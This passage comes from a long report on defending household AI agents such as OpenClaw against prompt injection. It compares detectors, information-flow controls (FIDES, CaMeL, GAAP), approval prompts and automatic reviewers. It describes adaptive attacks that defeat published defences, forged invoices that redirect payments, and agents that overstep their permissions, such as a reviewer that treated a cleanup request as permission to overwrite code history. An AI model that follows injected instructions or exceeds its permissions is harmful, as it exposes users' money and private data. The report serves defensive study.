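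Internet scans count only the installations that respond, so they miss assistants hidden behind home routers. Without knowing the total, we can't tell whether Xataka's peak of 42,000 is a large or small share of owners. A scan also cannot detect whether the owner turned on approval, set up a reader agent for mail or enabled the sandbox, the additions that matter most for the plumber's invoice. OpenClaw's own audit command checks many such settings on the owner's machine, so collecting its results anonymously from volunteers would come much closer to showing how many owners use them.

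OpenClaw 2.0 refuses to start an exposed installation without authentication. Researchers could also test the effect of this default by repeating the early 2026 scans with the same method and comparing installations by version. If unauthenticated installations are common among older versions and rare among newer ones, the default will have achieved what the documentation's advice had not. If most owners have found a way around it, the case for enforcing limits outside the framework becomes stronger.

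## Whether a framework can detect or contain prompt injection

An owner who never changes a setting depends on the framework's defaults when an email carries hidden instructions. The framework can try to detect the instructions before the model acts on them. Because some will get through, it can also contain the damage by limiting what a hijacked agent can do. Detection requires a judgement about what a text means, while containment requires a record of where the text came from, which software can keep without interpreting the text.

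### How a detector works

Most prompt injection detectors are small language models trained on ordinary messages and known attacks to give the attacks high scores and the ordinary messages low ones. A developer picks a threshold, and the framework blocks or flags any text that scores above it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors, three of which work this way. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. A detector needs no changes to the main model, so a framework can in principle offer the same one to everybody.

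A detector's position in the loop determines what it can catch. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends built-in guardrails for the user's inputs, which redact personal information and look for jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make the model break its rules). OpenAI calls them "an effective first wave of protection" but warns that they are not foolproof. These guardrails would miss the plumber's email, because it enters the loop later as the result of a mailbox search. To catch it, the framework has to run the detector on every tool result before adding that result to the context, as OpenJarvis's developers describe.

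A classifier can also review the action the model requests. In Anthropic's automatic mode, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), probes check what Claude reads and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before they run. The second check has an advantage when an email's wording looks innocent, because a request to forward bank statements is still suspicious if the user only asked the agent to pay a plumber.

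### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the household assistant reads 10,000 messages in a year, about 27 a day, and 10 of them contain an injection. A detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary messages would catch 9 or 10 attacks and raise about 200 false alarms.

- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
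- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 200) ≈ 4.5 per cent

The user gets about four alarms a week, and 21 out of 22 are false. If the framework discards flagged messages, the user loses about 200 legitimate messages a year. If it asks the user about each one, the user soon starts approving them without checking. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Raising the detection threshold to reach that rate lets more attacks through.

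The same detector's alarms are much more reliable on a public address that attracts attackers. With 1,000 malicious messages in 10,000, it would catch 950 and raise 180 false alarms, so 84 per cent of its alarms would be real. A framework's developers cannot know which kind of inbox they are protecting, so they cannot choose one threshold that suits both. They can supply the detector, but someone who knows the inbox has to decide what happens after an alarm.

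### Attackers who adapt

The illustration assumes that the detector always catches 95 per cent. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed that such a figure can collapse quickly when attacks are tailored to the defence. They tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using methods tuned to each.

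The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues ran a loop instead. A program proposes an attack, tries it on the defended system, scores the outcome and uses the score to write a better attack. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand. The results for the defences against prompt injection include these:

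| Defence | Method | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%, from as low as 1% with fixed attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96%, from 2% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Run the agent again with a neutral task and compare the tool calls | 95% when the attacker knew the method |

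OpenClaw's markers around outside text use much the same idea as Spotlighting, so they probably give little protection against an attacker willing to experiment.

The texts that got past the detectors often did not look hostile. Many presented the harmful step as an office rule or a prerequisite for finishing the user's task. Nasr and colleagues concluded that detectors could not flag such texts without flagging many more harmless ones, and detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem.

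These attackers had unusual advantages. The automated attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A thief who sends the same text to a million households has neither advantage. Detectors can still stop that thief, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a useful but limited part of a larger defence. But a more patient thief with a copy of an open-source framework could read the scores too.

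### Labels instead of judgements

FIDES, which Microsoft added to Agent Framework in 2026, takes the containment approach. Its design comes from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Every piece of content has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be public, private or "user identity", the most sensitive level, for credentials and personal identifiers.

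When the framework combines two pieces of content, the result takes the stricter label on each scale. A trusted, private bank statement and an untrusted, public web page together make an untrusted, private context. Before each tool call, the framework compares the context's label with the labels the tool accepts.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) follows an attack on a programming assistant through these checks. The same steps in the household assistant would look like this:

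1. The user asks the assistant to pay the plumber. The request is trusted and public.
2. The assistant searches the mailbox. The mail tool labels the plumber's email untrusted and private, and the whole context takes on those labels.
3. The hidden instructions fool the model, which requests the user's bank statements. FIDES allows this, since reading them sends nothing out. The context stays untrusted and private.
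4. The model requests an email that would send the statements to the attacker. The developer has set the outgoing mail tool to accept only public information, so FIDES refuses the call before it runs.
5. The model tries a payment to the attacker instead. The payment tool does not accept an untrusted context, so FIDES refuses that too.

FIDES would refuse the same calls even if an attacker had completely fooled the model. By default, it blocks the call and returns an error. A developer can choose to turn each refusal into an approval prompt, which names the tool and the label that caused the problem and lets the user override the refusal. Together, the rules keep an agent from combining private data, an attacker's text and an open channel to the outside, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

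A mail tool that accepts only public information would also refuse almost every ordinary reply, because most of a mailbox is private. The paper therefore allows a finer confidentiality label, a list of the people who may read something. When an agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a user named Alex asks an agent to answer outstanding mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them without being entitled to know. The label on a reply based on both messages is

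{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking. Nobody attacked anything here. In a household, the same rule would stop an assistant from passing a friend's confidences to a cousin who happened to ask about them. The friend would still depend on the user's answer to the prompt.

### What the rules cost

The invoice makes the rest of the run untrusted, so the rule that blocks a payment to a thief also blocks a payment to the plumber. Microsoft's developers acknowledge that this can be too conservative.

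By default, FIDES keeps untrusted text (an email, for example) out of the main model's context and puts a reference there instead. A second model with no tools reads the text and extracts what the task needs, such as the amount due. The main model passes a reference to that amount to the payment tool without reading the email. Willison proposed this arrangement, called the Dual LLM pattern, before FIDES existed.

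Costa and colleagues also let a rule treat the parts of a tool call differently. In their example, a message's recipient must come from a trusted source, while its text may come from a web search. A payment tool could likewise require an account from the user's saved payees and take only the amount from the invoice. An attacker could then inflate the bill but not redirect the money.

If the main model needs information from an untrusted text to plan, the second model can answer it with only yes or no, which leaves almost no room for hidden instructions. OpenAI similarly advises passing only fixed formats and predefined values between steps, and says this greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

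Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With the model GPT-4o and no rules, an ordinary agent fell for 152 injections. With the rules on, none succeeded. The percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking shows the price:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
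|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, task completion falls from 84 per cent without protection to 50 per cent with FIDES, a heavy loss for an assistant meant to do chores. A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 because o1 handled the references better, and models have improved a great deal since.

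Some failures come from the rules themselves, and no model can fix those. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is very close to paying an invoice.

The zero covers only attacks that make the agent take a forbidden action or send data where it may not go. An email can still trick the second model into writing a false summary, and an observer may learn a little from which tools the agent calls. The design also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but the malicious MCP server in the NSA's example changed its description after the user had approved it.

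The rules also don't check whether an action is sensible. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large amount, judged the payment suspicious without reading its description, and changed the password. The rules allowed this because amounts and dates counted as trusted data.

### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including Christoph Kern, proposed a stricter design called CaMeL in 2025. Kern's database interface at Google accepts only commands that a programmer wrote in advance, and CaMeL applies a related idea to agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes CaMeL as pairing a planning model that never sees what the tools return with a second model that reads the returned text but makes no decisions.

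*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the planner writes its plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and a separate layer checks each tool call based on where its data came from. For the household, the plan might be to find the plumber's latest invoice, extract the amount, pay the plumber's saved account and set a timer for three. The planner works from the user's request alone, so nothing in the email can add a step.

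Attackers can still tamper with the data that flows through the plan. An email might state a false amount, or a false account if the plan takes the account from the invoice. With the origin checks, a payment tool can reject an account number that came from a stranger's email, which a sandbox would let through.

FIDES lets its planner read untrusted text when necessary and then restricts what it may do next, whereas CaMeL's planner never reads such text. CaMeL's approach is most limiting when the right next step depends on the content of a message. Costa and colleagues put 44 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43 per cent of its Slack tasks in that category, but only 10 per cent of the travel tasks and 5 per cent of the office tasks. A plan written as a program can branch on foreseeable answers, for instance by paying today if the invoice is overdue, but it cannot provide for unexpected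 ones, such as a plumber's request for a photograph of the boiler.

Costa's team also measured an agent that could not read untrusted text and had no second model to read it. It let no injections through, even without rules, and completed between 38 and 57 per cent of the tasks in each environment. CaMeL has a second model to read such text and should complete more tasks, so these figures are closer to a lower bound on its completion rate than to an estimate of it.

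### Who writes the labels

FIDES leaves the difficult decision to whoever attaches the labels. They have to state what kind of data each tool returns and which contexts it accepts, and if they get either wrong, the guarantee does not hold for that tool.

In its May 2026 announcement, Microsoft wrote that the framework treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, and asked developers whether this default should be stricter. According to its newer documentation, unlabelled tool results count as untrusted by default, but still as public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that fetches bank statements, a mail tool whose only rule is a limit on confidentiality would therefore send the statements out.

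Connecting outside services takes more work. Microsoft offers an experimental gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. For each tool, a programmer must specify the structure of its output, write a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and write a rule or choose a ready-made one. Few owners of a household assistant could do this to connect their bank.

The framework could instead guess which tool results are untrusted or private. Microsoft suggests treating results from tools that reach the open internet as untrusted and results that require a login as private. Those guesses are right for a mailbox, and the owner doesn't have to configure them. But they rely partly on MCP servers' descriptions of their own tools, which a malicious server can falsify.

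The company behind a service is better placed to label its data. GitHub's MCP server can now mark content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as private. A mail provider could label messages in a similar way, since it can often verify that a message came from the address it shows.

Only the owner knows that the plumber is genuine and may send bills but not give instructions about the front door. A framework can therefore enforce the rules for everyone and supply reasonable labels for common services, but the household still has to decide whom to trust and with what. This is less work than building the protection from scratch, and a framework could ask for these decisions when the owner connects the mailbox.

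### Do stronger models make this less pressing?

Giving up about 40 per cent of the tasks an assistant could complete is hard to justify if the model resists nearly every injection by itself. The published figures have improved quickly. In late 2025, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. Some rivals did much worse.

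The Space Lab reports that by summer 2026, attackers had a success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2 per cent after one attempt and 2.0 per cent after fifteen on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks. This test may differ from the earlier one, so the drop between them is not a clean measurement. Comparing models within the 2026 test is safer. After fifteen attempts, the success rate was 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8, 5.9 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a framework that works with all of these models, the risk therefore varies tenfold with the choice of model, even if nobody changes a security setting.

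Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation the company published. It also cautions that the new model can be more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress for Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

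A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can repeat the attack for free. If an attacker emailed a million assistants and 0.2 per cent complied, the attack would affect two thousand households. Benchmark attacks differ from mass email, so this number is only an illustration, but it shows why a rate acceptable to one household may be too high for a framework with many users.

Resistance also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards. A personal assistant that clicks through a bank's website is closer to the graphical interface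 case.

Vendors' best results often include their own protections. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios when the model ran with the probes and action classifier of Anthropic's automatic mode. Without them, 3.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. Someone who connects Opus 5 to another framework may not get those protections. Even zero failures in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

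### Six thousand emails to one assistant

An experiment on OpenClaw gives the best evidence for optimism. The programmer Fernando Irarrázaval set up an OpenClaw assistant called Fiu with its own email address and a file of secrets, and used the website hackmyclaw.com to invite the public to make it leak them. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but nobody got the secrets.

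Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions telling it never to reveal credentials, run code or change its own files in response to an email. People impersonated administrators, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages. Irarrázaval could see from the model's reasoning that it kept referring back to the instructions.

The 6,000 emails were not independent attempts of typical quality. If they had been, the lack of any success would put the true success rate below about 0.05 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Fiu was able to answer emails, but Irarrázaval had told it not to because replying to all of them would have cost too much. Attackers therefore learned nothing from their failures, while those in *The Attacker Moves Second* got feedback after every try. Irarrázaval considers an attack spread over twenty exchanged messages more dangerous than twenty separate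 emails.

Fiu also had signs that it was being attacked. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume pointed to a coordinated security exercise. Obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it treat everything that followed as suspicious, so Irarrázaval changed the setup to process each email in a fresh context. An ordinary household assistant would get no such warning when one forged invoice arrived among hundreds of real ones, on a day when the user expected a bill.

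The contest also had a single target, a file that Fiu had no legitimate reason to share, so never revealing it was an easy rule to follow. The household assistant must pay some invoices and reject others, and a forged invoice may differ from a real one only in its account number. An attacker who changes that number does not need to persuade the model to break any rule.

The test emails used up more than 500 dollars in model fees, and Google suspended Fiu's account for three days after the flood of messages and automated requests set off its fraud checks. An attacker who only wants to disable someone's assistant would therefore not need an injection.

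Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection after his experiment, but he still would not give an agent arbitrary permissions. He suspects that smaller models would have done worse and says he would test them if he repeated the experiment. How well smaller models resist attacks matters more to OpenClaw's developers than to Anthropic, because OpenClaw's owners can connect any model, while Anthropic chooses the model in its own products. It also matters for OpenJarvis, which is designed to run small models at home. Wang and colleagues had already found that changing the model inside OpenClaw changed how often attacks succeeded.

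An owner might well switch to a local model for privacy. This would keep the family's letters off other people's servers, but a malicious letter might then take over the assistant more easily. FIDES would block the payment with either model, provided someone had labelled the mailbox correctly.

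## Whether user consent can be designed once for every application

A framework could collect a household's decisions about whom to trust through one standard mechanism in every application. Alternatively, the application developer could design a mechanism for the task, or users could write their own rules.

### One rule for everybody

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish product-level policies, which are the same for every user, from user-level policies, which each user sets. Their example is a product-level rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to send passport details. Approving more websites would help only the traveller.

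CaMeL and FIDES fix their policies for the whole product. Prudentia, a later system built on FIDES, lets the user override a refusal but asks again for every request. Product-level rules still suit limits a vendor wants to apply to everyone, such as Claude Duet's ban on trading stocks.

### How 21 systems handle a user's wishes

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems for user-level permissions, published between 2024 and 2026. They looked at how each system lets the user specify a rule, derives an internal rule from what the user entered, and enforces that rule. Some systems use more than one method for a step.

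| Step | What the systems do (number of systems) |
|---|---|
| Specify | Accept plain language (6), offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never" (5), use security labels (3), accept structured rules (2) or program code (1), or take no rules from the user (5) |
| Derive | Use the rule exactly as entered (9), have a model predict it from the request or context (7), have a model translate the user's words (4), translate by fixed steps (2), or keep no internal rule (1) |
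| Enforce | Check with ordinary code (12), rely on a model's judgement or on code a model writes (7), ask the user (3), leave it to the tool's provider (1), or have no mechanism (1) |

In Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026), a user types a request to grant access to the calendar for July, a model turns it into a formal permission, and the user can correct the result before it takes effect. However, two permissions may cover the same access, so removing one doesn't always revoke that access, and the user has to keep track of the overlaps.

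Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims: little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and deterministic enforcement, which gives the same answer every time. Twelve systems pursue the first, eleven the second and twelve the third, but none fully achieves all three. The aims conflict because exact rules take work to write, and a model that does this work for the user may misunderstand what they want. Michael and Roesner still think a system could achieve all three, since several manage two. They also found that only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

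### Constant prompts or an unseen reviewer

They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most offered either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

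With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm by itself, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked. OpenAI's Codex was clearer, with a separate switch for its automatic reviewer that was off by default. But the switch applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not have the reviewer check web searches while approving payments personally.

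Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while running, and none relied on a model alone to infer what the user wanted. Wang, Li and Tian took this as evidence that human participation is indispensable. That evidence is weaker now that Anthropic has made an automatic reviewer the default for many of its users. Their better argument is that a model can lack the information it needs. For example, it can't work out whether a user minds a cousin hearing about a sister's operation if the user has never mentioned it.

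### What people do with approval prompts

Most evidence on approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them, comes from programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93 per cent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do push back when they have something substantial to judge. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in the mode that skips approval prompts.

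Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt, partway through a coding session, showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The low overall rate may partly reflect that the testers were not working on their own projects and had less reason to care. Anthropic also sells the automatic reviewer that did better in the comparison. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, since the testers had no more at stake at the beginning than at the end.

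For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real figures are probably worse.

Care in one task doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was still 61 per cent. Developers who knew of at least one security incident were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much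 they used agents.

These results may not transfer to a household. A programmer approves dozens of commands for one job, while someone at home may see a few requests that involve money or family. Attitudes to data also differ. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 58.9 per cent would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but a household assistant needs that access from the first day.

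### Ordinary users and standing rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the day's tasks required.

One group had to allow or refuse every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

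| | Decide every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were prompted about. It is unclear from Yan's study why they approved more than the other groups did, though having written the rules may have made the later prompts feel safer. The three groups reported similar levels of control, so a user's sense of control is a poor test of a consent design.

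The simulation involved no real money or private messages, and some of the "unrequested" actions were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most participants in every group approved. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

Choosing "never" for private information would have stopped both unrequested readings of private data without blocking anything needed that day, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because those who did so did not know which requests were coming. Yan suggests that the software propose narrower rules after detecting a pattern, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

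Yan's categories also allow a direct test of whether a framework can provide consent for every application. A "never" rule on spending money should cover every tool that does so, whoever made it. Yan had a model sort 120 tools by consequence from their names, descriptions and input formats, then simulated "never" rules. The rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked. The set included deliberately difficult tools, but none was designed to deceive the model. A developer who knows that a tool called "confirm booking" also charges a card can label it correctly, while a general framework has to guess or ask the user.

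### A model as the reviewer

OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex uses a second agent to decide requests that would otherwise go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

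The classifier in Anthropic's automatic mode receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so neither the agent nor a hostile email can persuade it to make a bad decision. But it also can't trace where a value came from. For the household assistant, it would receive "Pay the plumber's invoice" and a payment to some account, but not the email that supplied the account number.

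The companies have published several error rates:

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
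| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17 per cent is based on only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from about 9 to 30 per cent. On ordinary work, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of actions. In most of the cases it missed, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history. This kind of error matters for a household, where "sort out the plumber" could mean several things.

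Anthropic advises against relying on the classifier for high-stakes changes to critical systems, and OpenAI's researchers write that Auto-review does not guarantee security. But these automated reviewers do well compared with tired users. In the experiment, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed.

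Anthropic made automatic review the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It says it used the findings to strengthen the reviewer in all its products, but the published data cover only Claude Code. Yan's small study of everyday tasks is closer to household use. In that study, automatic review did no better than asking about everything, although the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them.

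### Remembering an answer

A framework can also reduce consent prompts by storing the user's decisions and applying them to later cases. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which does this for private data. GAAP tracks each item through the agent's plan and, before a tool call, works out who would receive it. If the user has already decided whether that recipient may have that item, GAAP applies the decision. Otherwise it pauses to ask the user and saves the answer.

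The household assistant might ask whether it may give the plumber the home address. If the user agrees, the permission covers that address and that plumber, whichever messaging tool the assistant uses. This permission is more precise than one to send email and easier to understand than a list of tool names.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP prevented every disclosure. Over 100 tasks, saved answers cut requests to the user from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. One complicated task needed 57 requests without saved answers and 7 with them. Most answers in these tests came from permissions the researchers had set in advance, so the results show that GAAP enforces decisions faithfully but do not show whether people make good decisions.

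On two benchmarks, GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for an unprotected agent, and cost 2.9 times as much. It completed up to 10 per cent fewer tasks. Someone also has to describe how each tool handles data, including, for an email tool, that the person in the "to" field receives the message. Stanley and colleagues expect a shared public library to supply these descriptions, so individual owners would not have to write them.

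GAAP protects only the confidentiality of data and doesn't check whether an action is right. If the bank already has permission to receive payment details, a payment to a thief's account may need no new permission. A framework could combine GAAP with FIDES to cover these cases.

### An approval layer without anyone to approve

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tests what an approval layer adds to OpenClaw. In March, Shan, Xin and colleagues ran 47 attack scenarios with six models, first without the layer and then with it. The layer let known safe operations through, checked the rest for suspicious patterns and intentions, and either blocked risky calls or held them for a person to approve or reject.

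The choice of model affected OpenClaw's resistance to attacks far more than the layer did. Without the layer, OpenClaw resisted 17 per cent of the 47 attacks with DeepSeek V3.2, the weakest model, and 83 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. With it, the figures rose to 19.1 per cent, or one more attack, and 91.5 per cent. The largest gain was with GPT 5.3 Codex, from 48.9 to 65.9 per cent.

Shan and colleagues did not test the layer with human operators, leaving that to future work. The layer refuses a held request when nobody answers in time, so these figures apply to a user who never approves a dangerous action, whereas real users do approve some. The layer stopped four additional attacks with Claude Opus 4.6. If all four had gone to a person who refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers, an average of about 0.5 attacks would have stayed blocked. The layer does better where it blocks a call outright,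 but then the user can't approve a legitimate exception.

### One day under two designs

Suppose the household assistant attempts ten actions in a day. In the uniform design, the framework prompts the user for approval before every tool call and shows the tool's name and arguments. Its developers can write this prompt once and use it for any tool.

In the tailored design, the developer has sorted the tools by consequence, and during installation the user has set rules that the framework enforces. The assistant may read mail, use the calendar and timer, write to saved contacts, and pay saved payees up to 200 euros. It may never read the bank history, and it must ask about everything else.

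| Time | Action | Uniform design | Tailored design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Check for new mail | Asks | Runs |
| 06:01 | Add a dentist's appointment to the calendar | Asks | Runs |
| 06:02 | Read the bank history to suggest a budget, which nobody requested | Asks | Blocks |
| 09:00 | Find the plumber's invoice | Asks | Runs |
| 09:01 | Pay 180 euros to the account on the invoice | Asks | Asks, because the account is not a saved payee |
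| 09:02 | Set a timer for three o'clock | Asks | Runs |
| 12:10 | Confirm dinner with a friend | Asks | Runs |
| 12:15 | Answer a cousin's email and mention the sister's operation | Asks | Runs |
| 15:00 | Unlock the front door | Asks | Asks |
| 18:00 | Permanently delete 40 old newsletters | Asks | Asks |

The uniform design produces ten prompts a day and the tailored design produces three. Under the uniform design, the morning mail check can't start until the user wakes up and approves it. The user would also reach the fiftieth prompt on the fifth day, instead of the seventeenth under the tailored design. Nobody has measured whether attention recovers overnight, so Anthropic's finding about long sessions may not apply across days.

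The prompt at 09:01 matters most if the invoice is forged. In the uniform design, it is the fifth request of the day and shows an unfamiliar account number much like any other argument. The tailored prompt can state that the user has never paid this account and that the number came from this morning's email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on how prompts present such information, in which 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests. Two of its four prompt designs contain the same facts, but one lists earlier actions by time and the other organises them around their combined consequences.

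Even a good prompt can't show the user whether the account belongs to the plumber, because a genuine plumber hired yesterday would trigger the same prompt. The user might have to phone to check.

The advantage of the tailored design also depends on users writing rules that settle decisions in advance. Nearly half of the participants who wrote rules in Yan's study chose "ask" for all four categories. If the household user did the same, and reading mail counted as access to private information, the assistant would ask about eight of the ten actions. OpenClaw's developers, who report that some users switch prompts off entirely after a few minutes, are experimenting with approval that takes the current task into account.

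The tailored design fails too. At 12:15 the assistant tells the cousin about the sister's operation without asking, because the cousin is a saved contact. An attentive user would have caught this under the uniform design. A GAAP-style rule would also trigger a prompt, because the user has never allowed the cousin to receive what the sister wrote. That would be the day's fourth prompt, and the sister's privacy would still depend on the user's answer.

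## Who controls what a personal agent remembers

The assistant could tell the cousin about the sister's operation only because it already had the information, which it might have read in an email three weeks earlier and the framework might have saved to persistent memory. An approval prompt can stop one message, but nobody asked the user, let alone the sister, whether the assistant should keep the fact at all.

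Responsibility for memory is hard to divide between the framework and the application developer, because the framework handles the notes without knowing which facts a household wants to keep, or for how long. A developer who gives no thought to memory may still release an assistant that remembers. *Agent memory*, the industry foundation AAIF's overview of OpenClaw, the memory libraries Mem0 and LangMem, and several other systems, points out that whoever builds the finished product still has to decide what it captures.

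### The life of one note

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways in which agents write to long-term memory. A text may explicitly tell the agent to remember something, or a standing instruction may tell it to save whatever seems useful. The framework may summarise a long conversation before cutting it, or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The model decides what to write in every case except the first. A plumber's account number, for example, probably gets saved through the standing instruction, without the user asking.

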